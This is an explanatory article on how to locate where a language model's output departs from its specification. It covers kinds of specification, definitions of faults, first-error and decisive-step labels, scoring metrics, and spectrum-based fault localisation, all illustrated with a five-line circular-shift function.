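# Localising where a language model's output departs from its specification

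## Specifications, departures and monitors

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a request, it generates an answer piece by piece. People use the answers as software, as worked solutions to problems and, where the model can operate tools, as commands that a computer carries out. An answer may differ from what the person wanted, often only in a small part, such as one wrong comparison in a function or one bad command in the middle of a long series of actions.

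Error localisation is the task of finding where an output departs from its specification. Programmers have always done this, mostly by hand. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) surveys decades of attempts to automate the work and notes that print statements and breakpoints still dominate in practice. The methods it covers start from a program that has visibly failed. When a language model writes the code, there is often no visible failure to start from, because nobody has run the code on the input that breaks it, and the only record of what it should do is the request that produced it.

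The *specification* is whatever determines what a model's output should be, and a *departure* is any way the output fails to satisfy it. A *monitor* is a person, program or other model that checks a model's output. An *oracle* is anything that can determine whether a result is right, such as a test suite or a reference answer.

### A five-line example

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a collection of short Python programming tasks. One task asks for a function that shifts the digits of a number x to the right by a given number of places, moving digits that drop off the end to the front, and returns the result as a string. The prompt adds an exception: "If shift > number of digits, return digits reversed."

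*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) illustrates its method with this task from HumanEval+, a version of the collection with more thorough tests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got the task wrong by a single symbol on the third line. The listing below is a reconstruction with the same error, not the model's own output.

```
1  def circular_shift(x, shift):
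2      s = str(x)
3      if shift >= len(s):
4          return s[::-1]
5      return s[-shift:] + s[:-shift]
```

Line 2 turns the number into a string of digits. Line 3 determines whether the function returns the string reversed (line 4) or with the last `shift` digits moved to the front (line 5), but it uses `>=` where it should use `>`. If x = 12 and shift = 2, the correct answer is "12", because shifting two digits by two places returns them to their original order. But the shift equals the number of digits, so the `>=` condition is true and line 4 returns "21".

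MacPaw, a software company, publishes a translation of the task into the Swift language with five tests. Working through them by hand for the five-line function gives this:

| x | shift | Right answer | Function returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | "001" | "001" |
| 12 | 2 | "12" | **"21"** |
| 97 | 8 | "79" | "79" |
| 12 | 1 | "21" | "21" |
| 11 | 101 | "11" | "11" |

Four of the five pass. The wrong symbol matters only when the shift equals the number of digits, so the function would pass a test suite that skipped that case.

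### Four kinds of specification

*Tests* are the most familiar kind. A test pairs an input with the result it should give, so a monitor that has tests can run the output and compare what it gets with the expected result. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that testing covers finitely many inputs and guarantees nothing about the others. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with model-generated ones, re-ran the projects' own test suites, and then inspected 212 changes by hand. It found that a high pass rate did not guarantee that the code was correct.

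A *formal contract* specifies, in code or in logic, what must hold for every permitted input. Its central part is usually a postcondition, a claim about the result. For the running example, the contract would require the reversed string if the shift exceeds the number of digits, and the shifted string otherwise. Lahiri distinguishes two ways a monitor can check a contract. It can evaluate the contract each time the program runs, which catches a violation only when one occurs. Or it can pass the program and contract to a verifier, a tool that tries to prove that the contract holds for all inputs. A verifier could not prove this contract for the five-line function, so it would reveal the problem even if nobody had thought to test the input (12, 2).

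Someone still has to get the contract right. Lahiri calls a contract *sound* if it does not reject valid programs and *complete* if it rejects the invalid ones. One of his examples is a contract for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain no repeats and only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returned the empty list would satisfy it, because the contract never required the shared elements to be in the result.

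Language models can also write contracts, but these may not be faithful to the requirement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program that might or might not meet it, and asked for a contract. A wrong program should fail a faithful contract. Each model wrote a well-formed, faithful contract for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. The figure for the strongest model, GPT-5.5, may be too low, because Wang and colleagues could not reliably classify some 42 percent of its well-formed contracts. A rarer but more worrying failure is a contract that a wrong program passes. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 of these, and 27 described the program's faulty behaviour as if it were the requirement. In the running example, such a contract would call for reversal whenever the shift is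 greater than *or equal to* the number of digits, and the verifier would then prove the faulty function correct.

A *written rule* is a standing requirement in ordinary language, such as a coding standard, a company's refund policy, or an instruction that an agent must not touch files outside one folder. It covers many outputs, and a monitor can cite it by paragraph to show exactly what went wrong. However, a monitor cannot execute it. Lahiri makes this point about GitHub's Spec Kit, a tool that organises AI coding around written requirements. The tool makes code easier to trace back to its purpose, but there is still no mechanical way to check the code against the requirements. A monitor has to read both the rule and the output and judge whether the output complies.

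The fourth and weakest kind of specification is *intent stated in a prompt*, which nearly every user of a language model supplies. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number, while another wants [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. A program that satisfies the first user departs from the second user's intent, even though the prompt is the same.

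*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes the difficulty in terms of sets. Let U be the set of programs that do what the user wants, so that a program p is correct exactly when p ∈ U. The user provides only an ordinary-language description, which has no formal meaning from which anyone could compute whether p belongs to U. A formal specification s has to supply that meaning. If s captures the description well, the set of programs that satisfy s should contain U. A program that violates s is then certainly wrong, but one that satisfies s may still lie outside U. Accurate tests are one-sided in the same way, so a failed test is much better evidence that a program is wrong than a passed test is that it is correct.

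According to Lahiri, the user is the only oracle for whether s captures the description. Research on localisation needs a more convenient criterion, so Gros and Devanbu stipulate that hidden tests fully define the intent: a program matches it if it passes them all. They also prefer to speak of code that fails to match intent rather than buggy code, partly because the cause may be an ambiguous prompt rather than a weakness in the model. The stipulation is harmless for the circular shift, since the prompt settles the disputed case, but it would be a problem for the duplicates. There, a hidden test can accept only one reading, so a model that followed the other would be counted wrong even though the prompt allowed its answer.

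### Faults, failures and three different jobs

Software engineers distinguish a defect in a program from the wrong output it can cause. De Souza and colleagues take their terms for these from an IEEE standard. A *fault* is the defective part of the program. Executing it may make the program's internal state wrong, and if that state leads to a wrong output, the program has had a *failure*. In the running example, the fault is the symbol `>=`, and the failure is the output "21" instead of "12".

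A fault can be executed without causing a failure in more than one way. With x = 12 and shift = 1, the function executes line 3 and the comparison evaluates correctly. With x = 11 and shift = 2, the comparison sends the function down the wrong branch, which reverses "11" and returns "11", the correct answer. Checking only the outputs would not reveal the fault in either run. A failure is not enough to identify the fault either, because "21" could result from a wrong comparison on line 3, a missing special case or a mistake in line 5.

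A monitor may face three jobs. *Detection* is deciding whether the output contains a departure. *Localisation* is identifying the token, line, sentence or step that contains it. *Repair* is changing the output so that it satisfies the specification. A failed test detects a departure without localising it, and discarding a function and requesting a new one may repair the output without localisation. A monitor can also attempt localisation before detection, by giving each line a probability that it will need an edit without deciding whether any line does.

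A single reviewer can give a verdict, locate the fault and correct it in one response, but the tasks then interfere with each other. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models a requirement and a program, with no tests to run. The fullest version of their prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict, then an explanation that referred to particular lines, then corrected code. GPT-4o rejected 26.2 percent of the correct HumanEval programs when it had to give only a verdict, 58.5 percent when it also had to explain, and 73.2 percent when it had to supply a fix as well. Its acceptance of wrong programs fell from 2.4 percent to zero, so the extra demands made it stricter but not more discerning. The size of the effect depends on the model. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, false rejections rose only from 25.6 to 34.1 percent. The rates for these older models may not carry over to current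 ones, but requiring a monitor to always name a fault is still likely to push it towards reporting faults in correct output.

### The two ends of a location

A departure is a relation between a specification and an output, so locating one means identifying both the clause of the specification that is broken and the part of the output that breaks it. "Line 3 is wrong" is an incomplete report because it omits the clause.

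Even in a five-line program, identifying the broken clause takes some care. The task has a general clause (shift the digits) and an exception (reverse them if the shift exceeds their number). Read strictly, the function breaks the general clause, because it reverses the digits in a case where it should shift them. It obeys the exception, because it reverses the digits every time the shift exceeds their number. The exception can still look like the broken clause, because the faulty symbol is in the line that implements it. A monitor that checked the specification clause by clause would flag the general clause, and might then search for the fault in line 5, which implements that clause correctly.

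A report can therefore be wrong about either the specification or the code. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 14.1 percent of them, the model added a requirement that was not in the task, and in another 11.7 percent it misread an actual requirement. Those reports are wrong about the specification, even if they identify precise lines. A further 13.2 percent wrongly alleged a boundary error, typically `<` in place of `≤`. A true report on the circular shift would take the same form, so the form of a complaint does not show whether it is true. The largest group, 48.2 percent, made a broad charge of faulty logic, often without a checkable counterexample.

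In the output, a departure can be located at a symbol, a line or a step, and researchers use competing definitions of which unit counts as the location. These definitions happen to give the same location in the running example, because changing one symbol repairs everything.

### A prompt, an output and nothing else

The prompt for the circular shift is more informative than most because it includes two worked examples. One of them, which says that `circular_shift(12, 2)` should give "12", is the case that fails. A monitor that ran the examples would catch the departure. Without them, it would have only the two sentences of prose and the model's answer, with no failed test or other sign to show where the error is, or whether there is one. Gros and Devanbu describe this situation as common for generated code.

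The classic techniques that de Souza and colleagues survey compare the parts of a program that run in failing tests with the parts that run in passing ones. Little such information is available for a language model's output, and the possible substitutes for a failing test depend largely on how much of the generating model the monitor can access.

At minimum, a monitor has access to the output text. A person reviewing code has only this, as does a second model that receives the answer in its prompt. A monitor that can also query the generating model can request new answers to the same prompt and compare them, or request a confidence rating for each line.

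More generous access includes *token probabilities*. Tokens are the short chunks of text a language model writes in, such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one, or a symbol like `>=`. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token is chosen and added to the context, and the process repeats. Suppose that on line 3 the model had given `>=` a probability of 0.55 and `>` a probability of 0.40. The finished text doesn't show that the choice was close, but a monitor with access to the probabilities would detect this. These probabilities are easy to obtain from openly released models but unavailable from some closed ones.

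A probability measures how likely the model is to write something, not whether it is right. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama 7B, an open code model, assigned a higher probability to a program that used the odd positions than to a correct one. The confidence it stated when asked did not favour the correct program either.

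The deepest access is to *activations*. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that encodes information about the token, what came before it and, to some degree, what may follow. These vectors are the activations. The model computes its output probabilities from the last layer's activations, but activations may hold information that those probabilities do not show. Ribeiro and colleagues take the vectors at the last token of a prompt that contains the whole program, which supports a verdict on the program but does not single out a line. To assess line 3, a monitor needs the vectors for that line's tokens.

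Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, and for most commercial models that means the company that owns it. Gros and Devanbu worked around this by feeding code that GPT-4o had written into Qwen 2.5 Coder and reading that model's activations instead. Qwen 2.5 Coder is an open model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), small enough to run locally. A monitor that has only text can therefore still obtain activation vectors for every token. But these vectors record how the small model processes the finished code, so they don't include any sign of doubt that GPT-4o's own activations may have held as it produced `>=`.

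## What counts as the location of an error, and how a localiser is scored

Changing `>=` to `>` on line 3 repairs the circular shift, which makes line 3 look like the obvious location of the fault. But an edit to a different line also repairs it. Suppose someone leaves line 3 alone and rewrites line 4:

```
3      if shift >= len(s):
4          return s[::-1] if shift > len(s) else s
```

When the shift equals the number of digits, the function still goes to line 4, but that line now correctly returns the digits unchanged. Both repaired versions are correct on every input. Anyone scoring a monitor on this function needs a definition of a fault to decide whether the monitor should flag line 3, line 4 or either of them.

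### Faults defined by what a replacement would achieve

Bergstra (2012), in *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults*, observes that writers on software testing constantly use the word "fault" but almost never explain it, except to contrast it with a failure.

*Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) defines a fault by comparing programs. The *competence domain* of a program is the set of inputs on which it does what the specification requires. For the circular shift, this set contains every pair of x and shift except those where the shift equals the number of digits and the digits read differently backwards. So (12, 1) and (11, 2) belong to it, but (12, 2) does not. One program is *more correct* than another if its competence domain includes the whole of the other's, and *strictly* more correct if it also includes at least one further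 input. This ordering is called relative correctness. A part of a program is a fault if some replacement for it makes the program strictly more correct.

A repair must keep the whole of the old competence domain. Changing line 4 to `return s` would fix (12, 2) but break (97, 8), where the function correctly reverses the digits, so that edit does not show that line 4 is a fault. The longer rewrite above does show it, because it fixes the failing inputs and breaks nothing. Line 5 is not a fault, because the failing inputs never reach it, so replacing line 5 alone could not correct any of them.

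Diallo and colleagues use two numbers to describe such a program. *Fault density* is how many faults it contains, and *fault depth* is the smallest number of fault removals that would make it correct. The circular shift has a depth of 1 and a density of at least 2. Even for so short a function, the density is only a lower bound, because a contrived rewrite of line 2 would also work. It could reverse the digits in advance whenever the shift equals the number of digits, so that the reversal on line 4 restores them. The density depends on how finely one divides the program and which replacements one considers.

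Their own example is a loop that should add up elements 1 to N of an array but adds up elements 0 to N − 1. A programmer can repair it by moving both the start and the end of the loop, or by making the loop read element i + 1 instead of element i. The density is again 2 and the depth 1. Changing only the start of the loop does not help, so the start on its own is not a fault. Once the programmer makes either repair, the other part stops being a fault, and making both repairs produces a wrong program again. Whether a part is faulty therefore depends on the current state of the rest of the program.

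A second example shows why the definition requires improvement rather than full correctness. Diallo and colleagues took a correct program that writes a number as a difference of two squares, and altered it in three places. A tool then generated 48 variants of the altered program, each with one arithmetic operator replaced. None of the 48 was correct, but two were strictly more correct than the altered program. One of these did not lead to a correct program, but two further replacements in the other restored the original. A search that accepted only fully correct variants would have stopped after the first 48 without finding any location.

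The definition still needs a limit on size. A "part" may be any set of statements, so the whole of any incorrect program counts as a fault, since one could replace it with a correct program. Bergstra requires a fault to be small compared with the program and sets the limit at 5 percent of the program's length, though he concedes that any such figure is arbitrary. He also allows a fault to consist of several separate fragments if their combined length is under the limit. Whether a fault meets the limit can depend on the unit of measurement. Line 3 is a fifth of the lines in the circular shift, which is over the limit, but its comparison operator is only one of about 44 symbols, which is under it.

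### Labels from the smallest repair

A dataset for scoring monitors needs one answer for each output, even when several parts could be repaired, so Gros and Devanbu choose the smallest repair they can find. They start with 1,775 programming problems from four collections, which range from short exercises to functions from popular GitHub projects. A model writes one solution to each problem, and hidden tests separate working solutions from failing ones.

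For each failing solution, Gros and Devanbu ask two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, for a correction that changes as little as possible. They give these models details of the failing tests, longer instructions and, where one exists, a reference solution, none of which the original model had. They discard any correction that fails a test and keep the one with the fewest changed or inserted lines. If neither model succeeds, they use the reference solution, which usually differs far more from the failed program. If there is no reference solution, they drop the program from the dataset. About 82 percent of the patches come from the two models.

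A standard comparison tool then lines up the original program with its patch. A token counts as correct if the patch keeps it and inserts nothing directly before it. A line or a whole program counts as correct if all its tokens do. Programs that originally passed the tests have no patch, so all their tokens count as correct.

The rule about insertions covers missing code, which has no token to label. In the alternative repair of the circular shift, the new code comes after `s[::-1]`, so the rule would label the next token "incorrect", probably the line break, although nothing is wrong with that token.

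The two repairs of the circular shift also show how much a score can depend on the choice of patch. Each changes exactly one line, so counting changed lines can't decide between them. The patch in the dataset changes line 3. A monitor that flagged only line 4 would be penalised twice, for a false alarm on line 4 and a miss on line 3, even though line 4 is a fault by the definition of Diallo and colleagues. Scores against minimal patches may therefore understate how often a monitor points to a place where a repair would work.

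Gros and Devanbu acknowledge that their patches are only approximately minimal and suspect that no general procedure could determine whether a patch is the smallest possible. Diallo and colleagues point out that a patch that passes the tests may still fail on inputs that the original program handled correctly.

### The first error in a chain of reasoning

The smallest edit is a poor way to locate an error in a mathematical derivation, because correcting one step often changes the numbers in all the later ones. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels only the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 step-by-step solutions that language models wrote to mathematics problems. The label is the number of that step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct.

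One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Steps 0 and 1 of the solution correctly subtract 360° to get cos 208°. Step 2 turns 208° into −28° by claiming that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false. Step 3 replaces −28° with 28°, which is valid because an angle and its negative have the same cosine, but the error in step 2 has already made the result wrong. The correct answer is 152. The label for this solution is 2. Zheng and colleagues leave the later steps unlabelled because people can reasonably disagree about whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

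Some uses require finding more than the first error. *MPBench* (2025), a collection of reasoning problems that combine text and images, has one task for finding the first error and another for finding all of them, because judging every step gives more detailed feedback for training a model.

Even the location of the first error can be hard to agree on. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and gave them reference solutions. They kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same answer, and so discarded about 30 percent. The first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8 percent of the wrong solutions kept from Omni-MATH, a source of Olympiad-level problems, compared with 95.9 percent of correct solutions to grade-school problems. The remaining labels are probably reliable, but the collection must underrepresent errors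 whose location is disputable.

The label also depends on how a solution is divided into steps. Some solutions had many short paragraphs and others a few long ones, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide them again before the annotators saw them.

### The decisive step in an agent's run

When an agent fails at a task, researchers often look for the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When collection of failed agent runs, defines this step in terms of the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and observations. An error at one step is decisive if the run would succeed when the action at that step is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is kept, and the run continues from there. If several steps meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

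*Who Broke the System?* (2026) expresses the same idea as a set. For a failed trajectory τ, let K(τ) be the set of steps whose correction, one at a time, would turn the failure into a success. The decisive step is then

t* = min K(τ)

A first error has to be wrong in itself, whereas a decisive step has to change the outcome. Suppose an agent has to change a price in a spreadsheet. At step 2 it misspells the file name, gets an error message and tries again with the right name. At step 5 it edits the wrong row, and at step 6 it saves the file. The first error is at step 2, but the decisive step is step 5. An output can also have a first error but no decisive step, if its result is right. Among solutions that reached the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of those to grade-school problems and 51.8 percent of those to Omni-MATH problems. *ReCast* (2026), a paper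 on attributing agents' failures, states explicitly that a label for the decisive step does not show whether the other steps are correct.

The set K(τ) may be empty. If the agent had edited the wrong row and also entered the wrong price, correcting either mistake alone would not have made the task succeed. *DCFA* (2026) describes another attribution method, which in this case chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This requires a measure of partial failure, which many tasks lack.

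A more basic difficulty is that the decisive step depends on what a "correct action" may include. *Who Broke the System?* assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action at each step. If the ideal action at step 1 of the spreadsheet task could include a note about which row to edit, correcting step 1 would make the run succeed, and step 1 would become the decisive step although the agent did nothing wrong there. The more a correction is allowed to accomplish, the earlier the decisive step tends to be. Chance can also affect which step counts as decisive, because an agent that samples its actions might succeed on a second attempt whatever the correction was.

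According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the Who&When labels rest on experts' judgement of what a correction would have achieved, not on reruns. The paper's method likewise has a model assess each possible correction without running it. When several corrections seem sufficient, the method applies further rules to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that only carried it forward or revealed it.

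### Origin and visible symptom

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this separation in chains of reasoning. Many monitors read a solution from the top and check whether each step follows from the problem and the steps accepted so far. The error becomes visible at the first step such a monitor rejects, but it may have entered earlier, in a step that looked plausible at the time. For example, a solution might misread a weekly wage as a monthly one, and nothing would look odd until a later step calculated a yearly income about a quarter of the expected amount.

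Wang and colleagues therefore add a forward-looking check of whether each step is a sound basis for the next. If a step follows from earlier steps but does not support the next one, the error could be in either step, and the monitor examines that stretch more closely. They prove that no rule based only on the backward-looking checks can find all such places, since two solutions can give identical results on those checks and differ on the forward-looking one. Their experiment with sums over triangles of numbers is consistent with this result. A checker that used only the backward-looking checks did about as well as their method on the smallest triangles, but on the largest it scored 46.6 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for their method.

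In the circular shift, someone stepping through the call with x = 12 and shift = 2 would first see a wrong result on line 4, where the function builds "21". Execution reached line 4 because of the comparison on line 3. This is a reason to prefer line 3 as the location, which counting changed lines did not provide.

### Spans that people mark in prose

Ordinary prose often has neither tests nor clear steps, so people have to mark the wrong words by hand. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a competition in which 43 teams tried to find hallucinated spans, or content that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported, in language models' answers in 14 languages. The organisers reported high disagreement among the annotators about where the spans were.

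The scoring uses this disagreement. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), one team's account of its entry, a span receives a "soft" label if at least one annotator marked it and a "hard" label if more than half did. Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower "was completed in 1899", when the year was 1889. One annotator marks "1899", another marks "in 1899" and a third marks "completed in 1899". The hard label is "in 1899", because two of the three annotators marked all of it.

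For hard labels, the score is *intersection over union*, the number of characters that the prediction P shares with the label G divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

A monitor that marked only "1899" would share four characters with a seven-character label and score 4/7, or 0.57, even though it had identified the factual error exactly. For soft labels, the monitor gives each stretch of text a probability. The score is the correlation between these probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each stretch, which here is 1 for "1899", two thirds for "in" and one third for "completed".

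Annotators can disagree in this way without being careless. In the previous year's competition, five annotators judged each output as a whole. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) reports that the organisers reviewed 200 of the judgements and could reconstruct a line of reasoning behind every one.

### Scores for probabilities

Given a set of labels, the appropriate score depends on what the monitor reports. Many monitors give each line a probability that it needs an edit. Let pᵢ be this probability for line i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the label marks the line as wrong and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference over all N lines:

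B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better, but a low score is easy to get when errors are rare. Gros and Devanbu compare it with a rainforest, where a forecaster who predicts a 95 percent chance of rain every day will score well without any skill. The remedy is to compare the monitor with one that always predicts the base rate b, the overall share of wrong lines. That monitor's score is

B_ref = b(1 − b)

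and the *Brier skill score* is the proportion by which the real monitor improves on it:

BSS = (B_ref − B) / B_ref

A perfect monitor has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means no improvement over the base rate, and a monitor that is confidently wrong can fall well below 0.

If 10 of 100 lines of code are wrong, the base rate is 0.1 and the reference score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A monitor with a Brier score of 0.072 then has a skill of (0.09 − 0.072) / 0.09 = 0.2.

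One monitor with this score gives a probability of 50 percent to ten lines, five of which are wrong, and 5.6 percent to the other ninety, which contain the remaining five errors. The first ten lines contribute 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the sum of squares and the other ninety contribute about 4.7, for an average of 0.072 and a skill of 0.2. A reviewer with this monitor could find half the errors by reading a tenth of the code. Gros and Devanbu note that forecasters in other fields conventionally regard a skill above 0.05 as worthwhile.

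*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, one sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent. For each bin m with nₘ predictions, one compares the average stated probability, confₘ, with the share of lines that were actually wrong, freqₘ. The *expected calibration error* is the weighted average of the differences:

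ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |freqₘ − confₘ|

A monitor can have a calibration error of zero and still be useless. If it assigns each of the 100 lines a 10 percent probability of being wrong, and 10 of them are wrong, all its predictions fall into one bin where the stated probability matches the share of wrong lines, so the calibration error is zero. The Brier score is (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09, the same as the reference, so the skill score is also zero. Gros and Devanbu call this "bucket collapse" and report the skill score alongside the calibration error for that reason.

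Another measure ignores the size of the probabilities and looks only at their order. The *AUC*, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong line has a higher probability than a randomly chosen correct line, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(p_wrong > p_correct) + ½ P(p_wrong = p_correct)

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every wrong line ranks above every correct one. The table compares three monitors on the same 100 lines. The third picks out the same ten lines as the second but exaggerates all its probabilities.

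| Monitor's answers | Brier score | Skill | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every line | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% for ten lines, 5.6% for the rest | 0.072 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 90% for the same ten, 30% for the rest | 0.142 | −0.58 | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The exaggerating monitor has a negative skill although it separates the lines just as well as the second monitor. *Platt scaling* corrects this kind of error. It passes each raw score s through a logistic curve with two adjustable parameters:

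p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

With α = 4.72 and β = −4.25, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.50 and a raw score of 0.3 becomes 0.056, so the third monitor's scores become the same as the second's. Fitting the two parameters requires labelled examples. Gros and Devanbu fit them on four fifths of their data, apply them to the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been the test set.

Platt scaling keeps the order of the lines as long as α is positive, so it does not change the AUC. It cannot add information that the raw scores lack. If the scores contain almost no information, the best fit pushes every prediction towards the base rate, as happened with token probabilities in Gros and Devanbu's experiments.

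### Scores for rankings and single answers

Some monitors only rank the lines from most to least suspicious. The *top-k hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs in which at least one of the k highest-ranked lines is wrong. For M wrong outputs, where Tⱼ is the set of the top k lines in output j and Gⱼ is the set of lines that the label marks,

Hit@k = (number of outputs j with Tⱼ ∩ Gⱼ ≠ ∅) / M

This suits a reviewer who has time to check k places, but the figure is hard to interpret without the length of the outputs and the number of wrong lines in them. Five lines chosen at random from the 100 above would include a wrong one about 42 percent of the time, and in a five-line function a top-5 hit is certain.

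A monitor that names a single step, or reports that there is no error, needs a score that covers both possibilities. Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies. A_wrong is the share of wrong solutions for which the monitor names exactly the right first error, and A_correct is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. They combine the two in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × A_wrong × A_correct / (A_wrong + A_correct)

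This score differs from the more common F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a monitor gains little by accepting everything or by finding fault with everything. Wang and colleagues list a result for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, which read each grade-school solution as a whole. It accepted 98.45 percent of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 45.89 percent of the wrong ones. The ordinary average of these figures is 72, while the F1 score is 63. A near miss earns no credit, so naming the step just after the first error scores the same as naming one far from it.

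### Wrong outputs only, or a mixture

A monitor's score can depend heavily on whether the test set includes correct outputs. For example, a test set might contain ten functions of ten lines each. If five functions are correct and the other five have two wrong lines each, 10 of the 100 lines are wrong.

One monitor identifies exactly which functions are wrong but cannot locate the errors within them. It gives every line of a wrong function a 20 percent probability of being wrong and every line of a correct function 0. Another monitor finds the two worst lines in a function but cannot detect whether anything is wrong with them. It gives two lines in every function a probability of 100 percent and the rest 0, and in the wrong functions those two lines are always the ones with errors.

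| Monitor | Skill, wrong functions only | Skill, all ten | AUC, wrong functions only | AUC, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects but cannot localise | 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Localises but cannot detect | 1 | −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

On the wrong functions alone, the first monitor is useless and the second is perfect. On all ten functions, the first has the higher skill because the second raises ten false alarms in the correct functions. The base rate also falls from 20 percent of lines to 10 percent, which changes the reference score. A positive line-level skill on a mixture therefore does not prove that a monitor can localise errors.

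The datasets in this section differ in whether they include correct outputs, which affects comparisons between them. A decisive step exists only if the run failed, so accuracy on Who&When does not measure false alarms on successful runs. *ProcessBench* includes correct solutions and reports its two accuracies both separately and as a combined score. In Gros and Devanbu's dataset, 822 of the 1,368 programs by GPT-4o are correct. That dataset also pools collections of very different difficulty. GPT-4o passed 85 percent of the HumanEval+ problems but only 24 percent of those from real GitHub projects. A monitor could gain some skill on the pooled data just by recognising which collection a program came from, so Gros and Devanbu also score each collection separately, against its own base rate.

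## Locating errors with tests and formal contracts

A single failed test gives little information about where a fault is, but a mixture of passing and failing tests can narrow the search.

### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

*Spectrum-based fault localisation* runs a program's tests, records which lines each test executes, and ranks the lines by how strongly their execution goes together with failure. A line that most failing tests run and few passing tests run is a good suspect. De Souza and colleagues list ten formulas that turn this idea into a score. One of the best known is Ochiai, which comes from molecular biology. For a given line, let ef be the number of failing tests that execute it, nf the number of failing tests that do not, and ep the number of passing tests that execute it. Then

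Ochiai = ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep))

The score is 1 for a line that every failing test runs and no passing test runs, and 0 for a line that no failing test runs.

Three tests are enough to try this on the circular shift. The inputs (12, 1) and (123, 5) pass, and (12, 2) fails.

| Line | (12, 1) passes | (12, 2) fails | (123, 5) passes | ef | nf | ep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: convert to string | runs | runs | runs | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.58 |
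| 3: comparison | runs | runs | runs | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 4: return reversed | – | runs | runs | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0.71** |
| 5: return shifted | runs | – | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Line 4 ranks first. Line 3, which contains the wrong symbol, is second, tied with a harmless conversion to a string. More tests would not put line 3 ahead, because every failing run reaches line 4 and every run that reaches line 4 has already passed through line 3. Line 3 therefore always has at least as many passing runs counted against it as line 4. With the five tests from MacPaw's collection, the scores drop to 0.58 for line 4 and 0.45 for line 3.

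De Souza and colleagues describe the same pattern in larger programs. A faulty statement in a main class can rank too low because passing runs execute it too, and a harmless statement in an error handler can rank too high because only failing runs reach it. In the five-line example, line 4 is arguably a legitimate answer, since rewriting it would repair the function. The choice of line hardly matters there because anyone who looks at line 4 will also see the condition above it, but in a large project the condition might be in another file.

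Some techniques in the survey intervene in the run as well as observing it. One forces a condition in a failing run to go the other way and checks whether the result becomes right. For (12, 2), this sends the function to line 5, which returns "12", the correct answer, so the comparison on line 3 is the obvious suspect. This technique requires an extra run for every condition the tool tries, and it can find only faults that affect a branch. Another technique, *slicing*, keeps only the statements on which the wrong result depends. For (12, 2), it would discard line 5 and keep the other three. According to de Souza and colleagues, slices of real programs are usually still too large to inspect. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) notes that slicing has had mixed effects on whether a repair succeeds, and that many automated repair systems still rely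 on spectrum-based ranking.

All of this assumes that the failing test is right. Saboor Yaraghi, Gharachorlu and colleagues point out in *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) that many failures in industrial testing come from the test script. In one of their examples, a test of Python's function for the length of a vector failed although the function worked, because the test required exact equality between two decimal numbers whose last digits can differ on some machines. Their method estimates from a single failure log which parts of the script ran, then asks a language model to rank them by how likely they are to be faulty. A faulty block was among the top three in 81 percent of cases.

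### What a verifier reports

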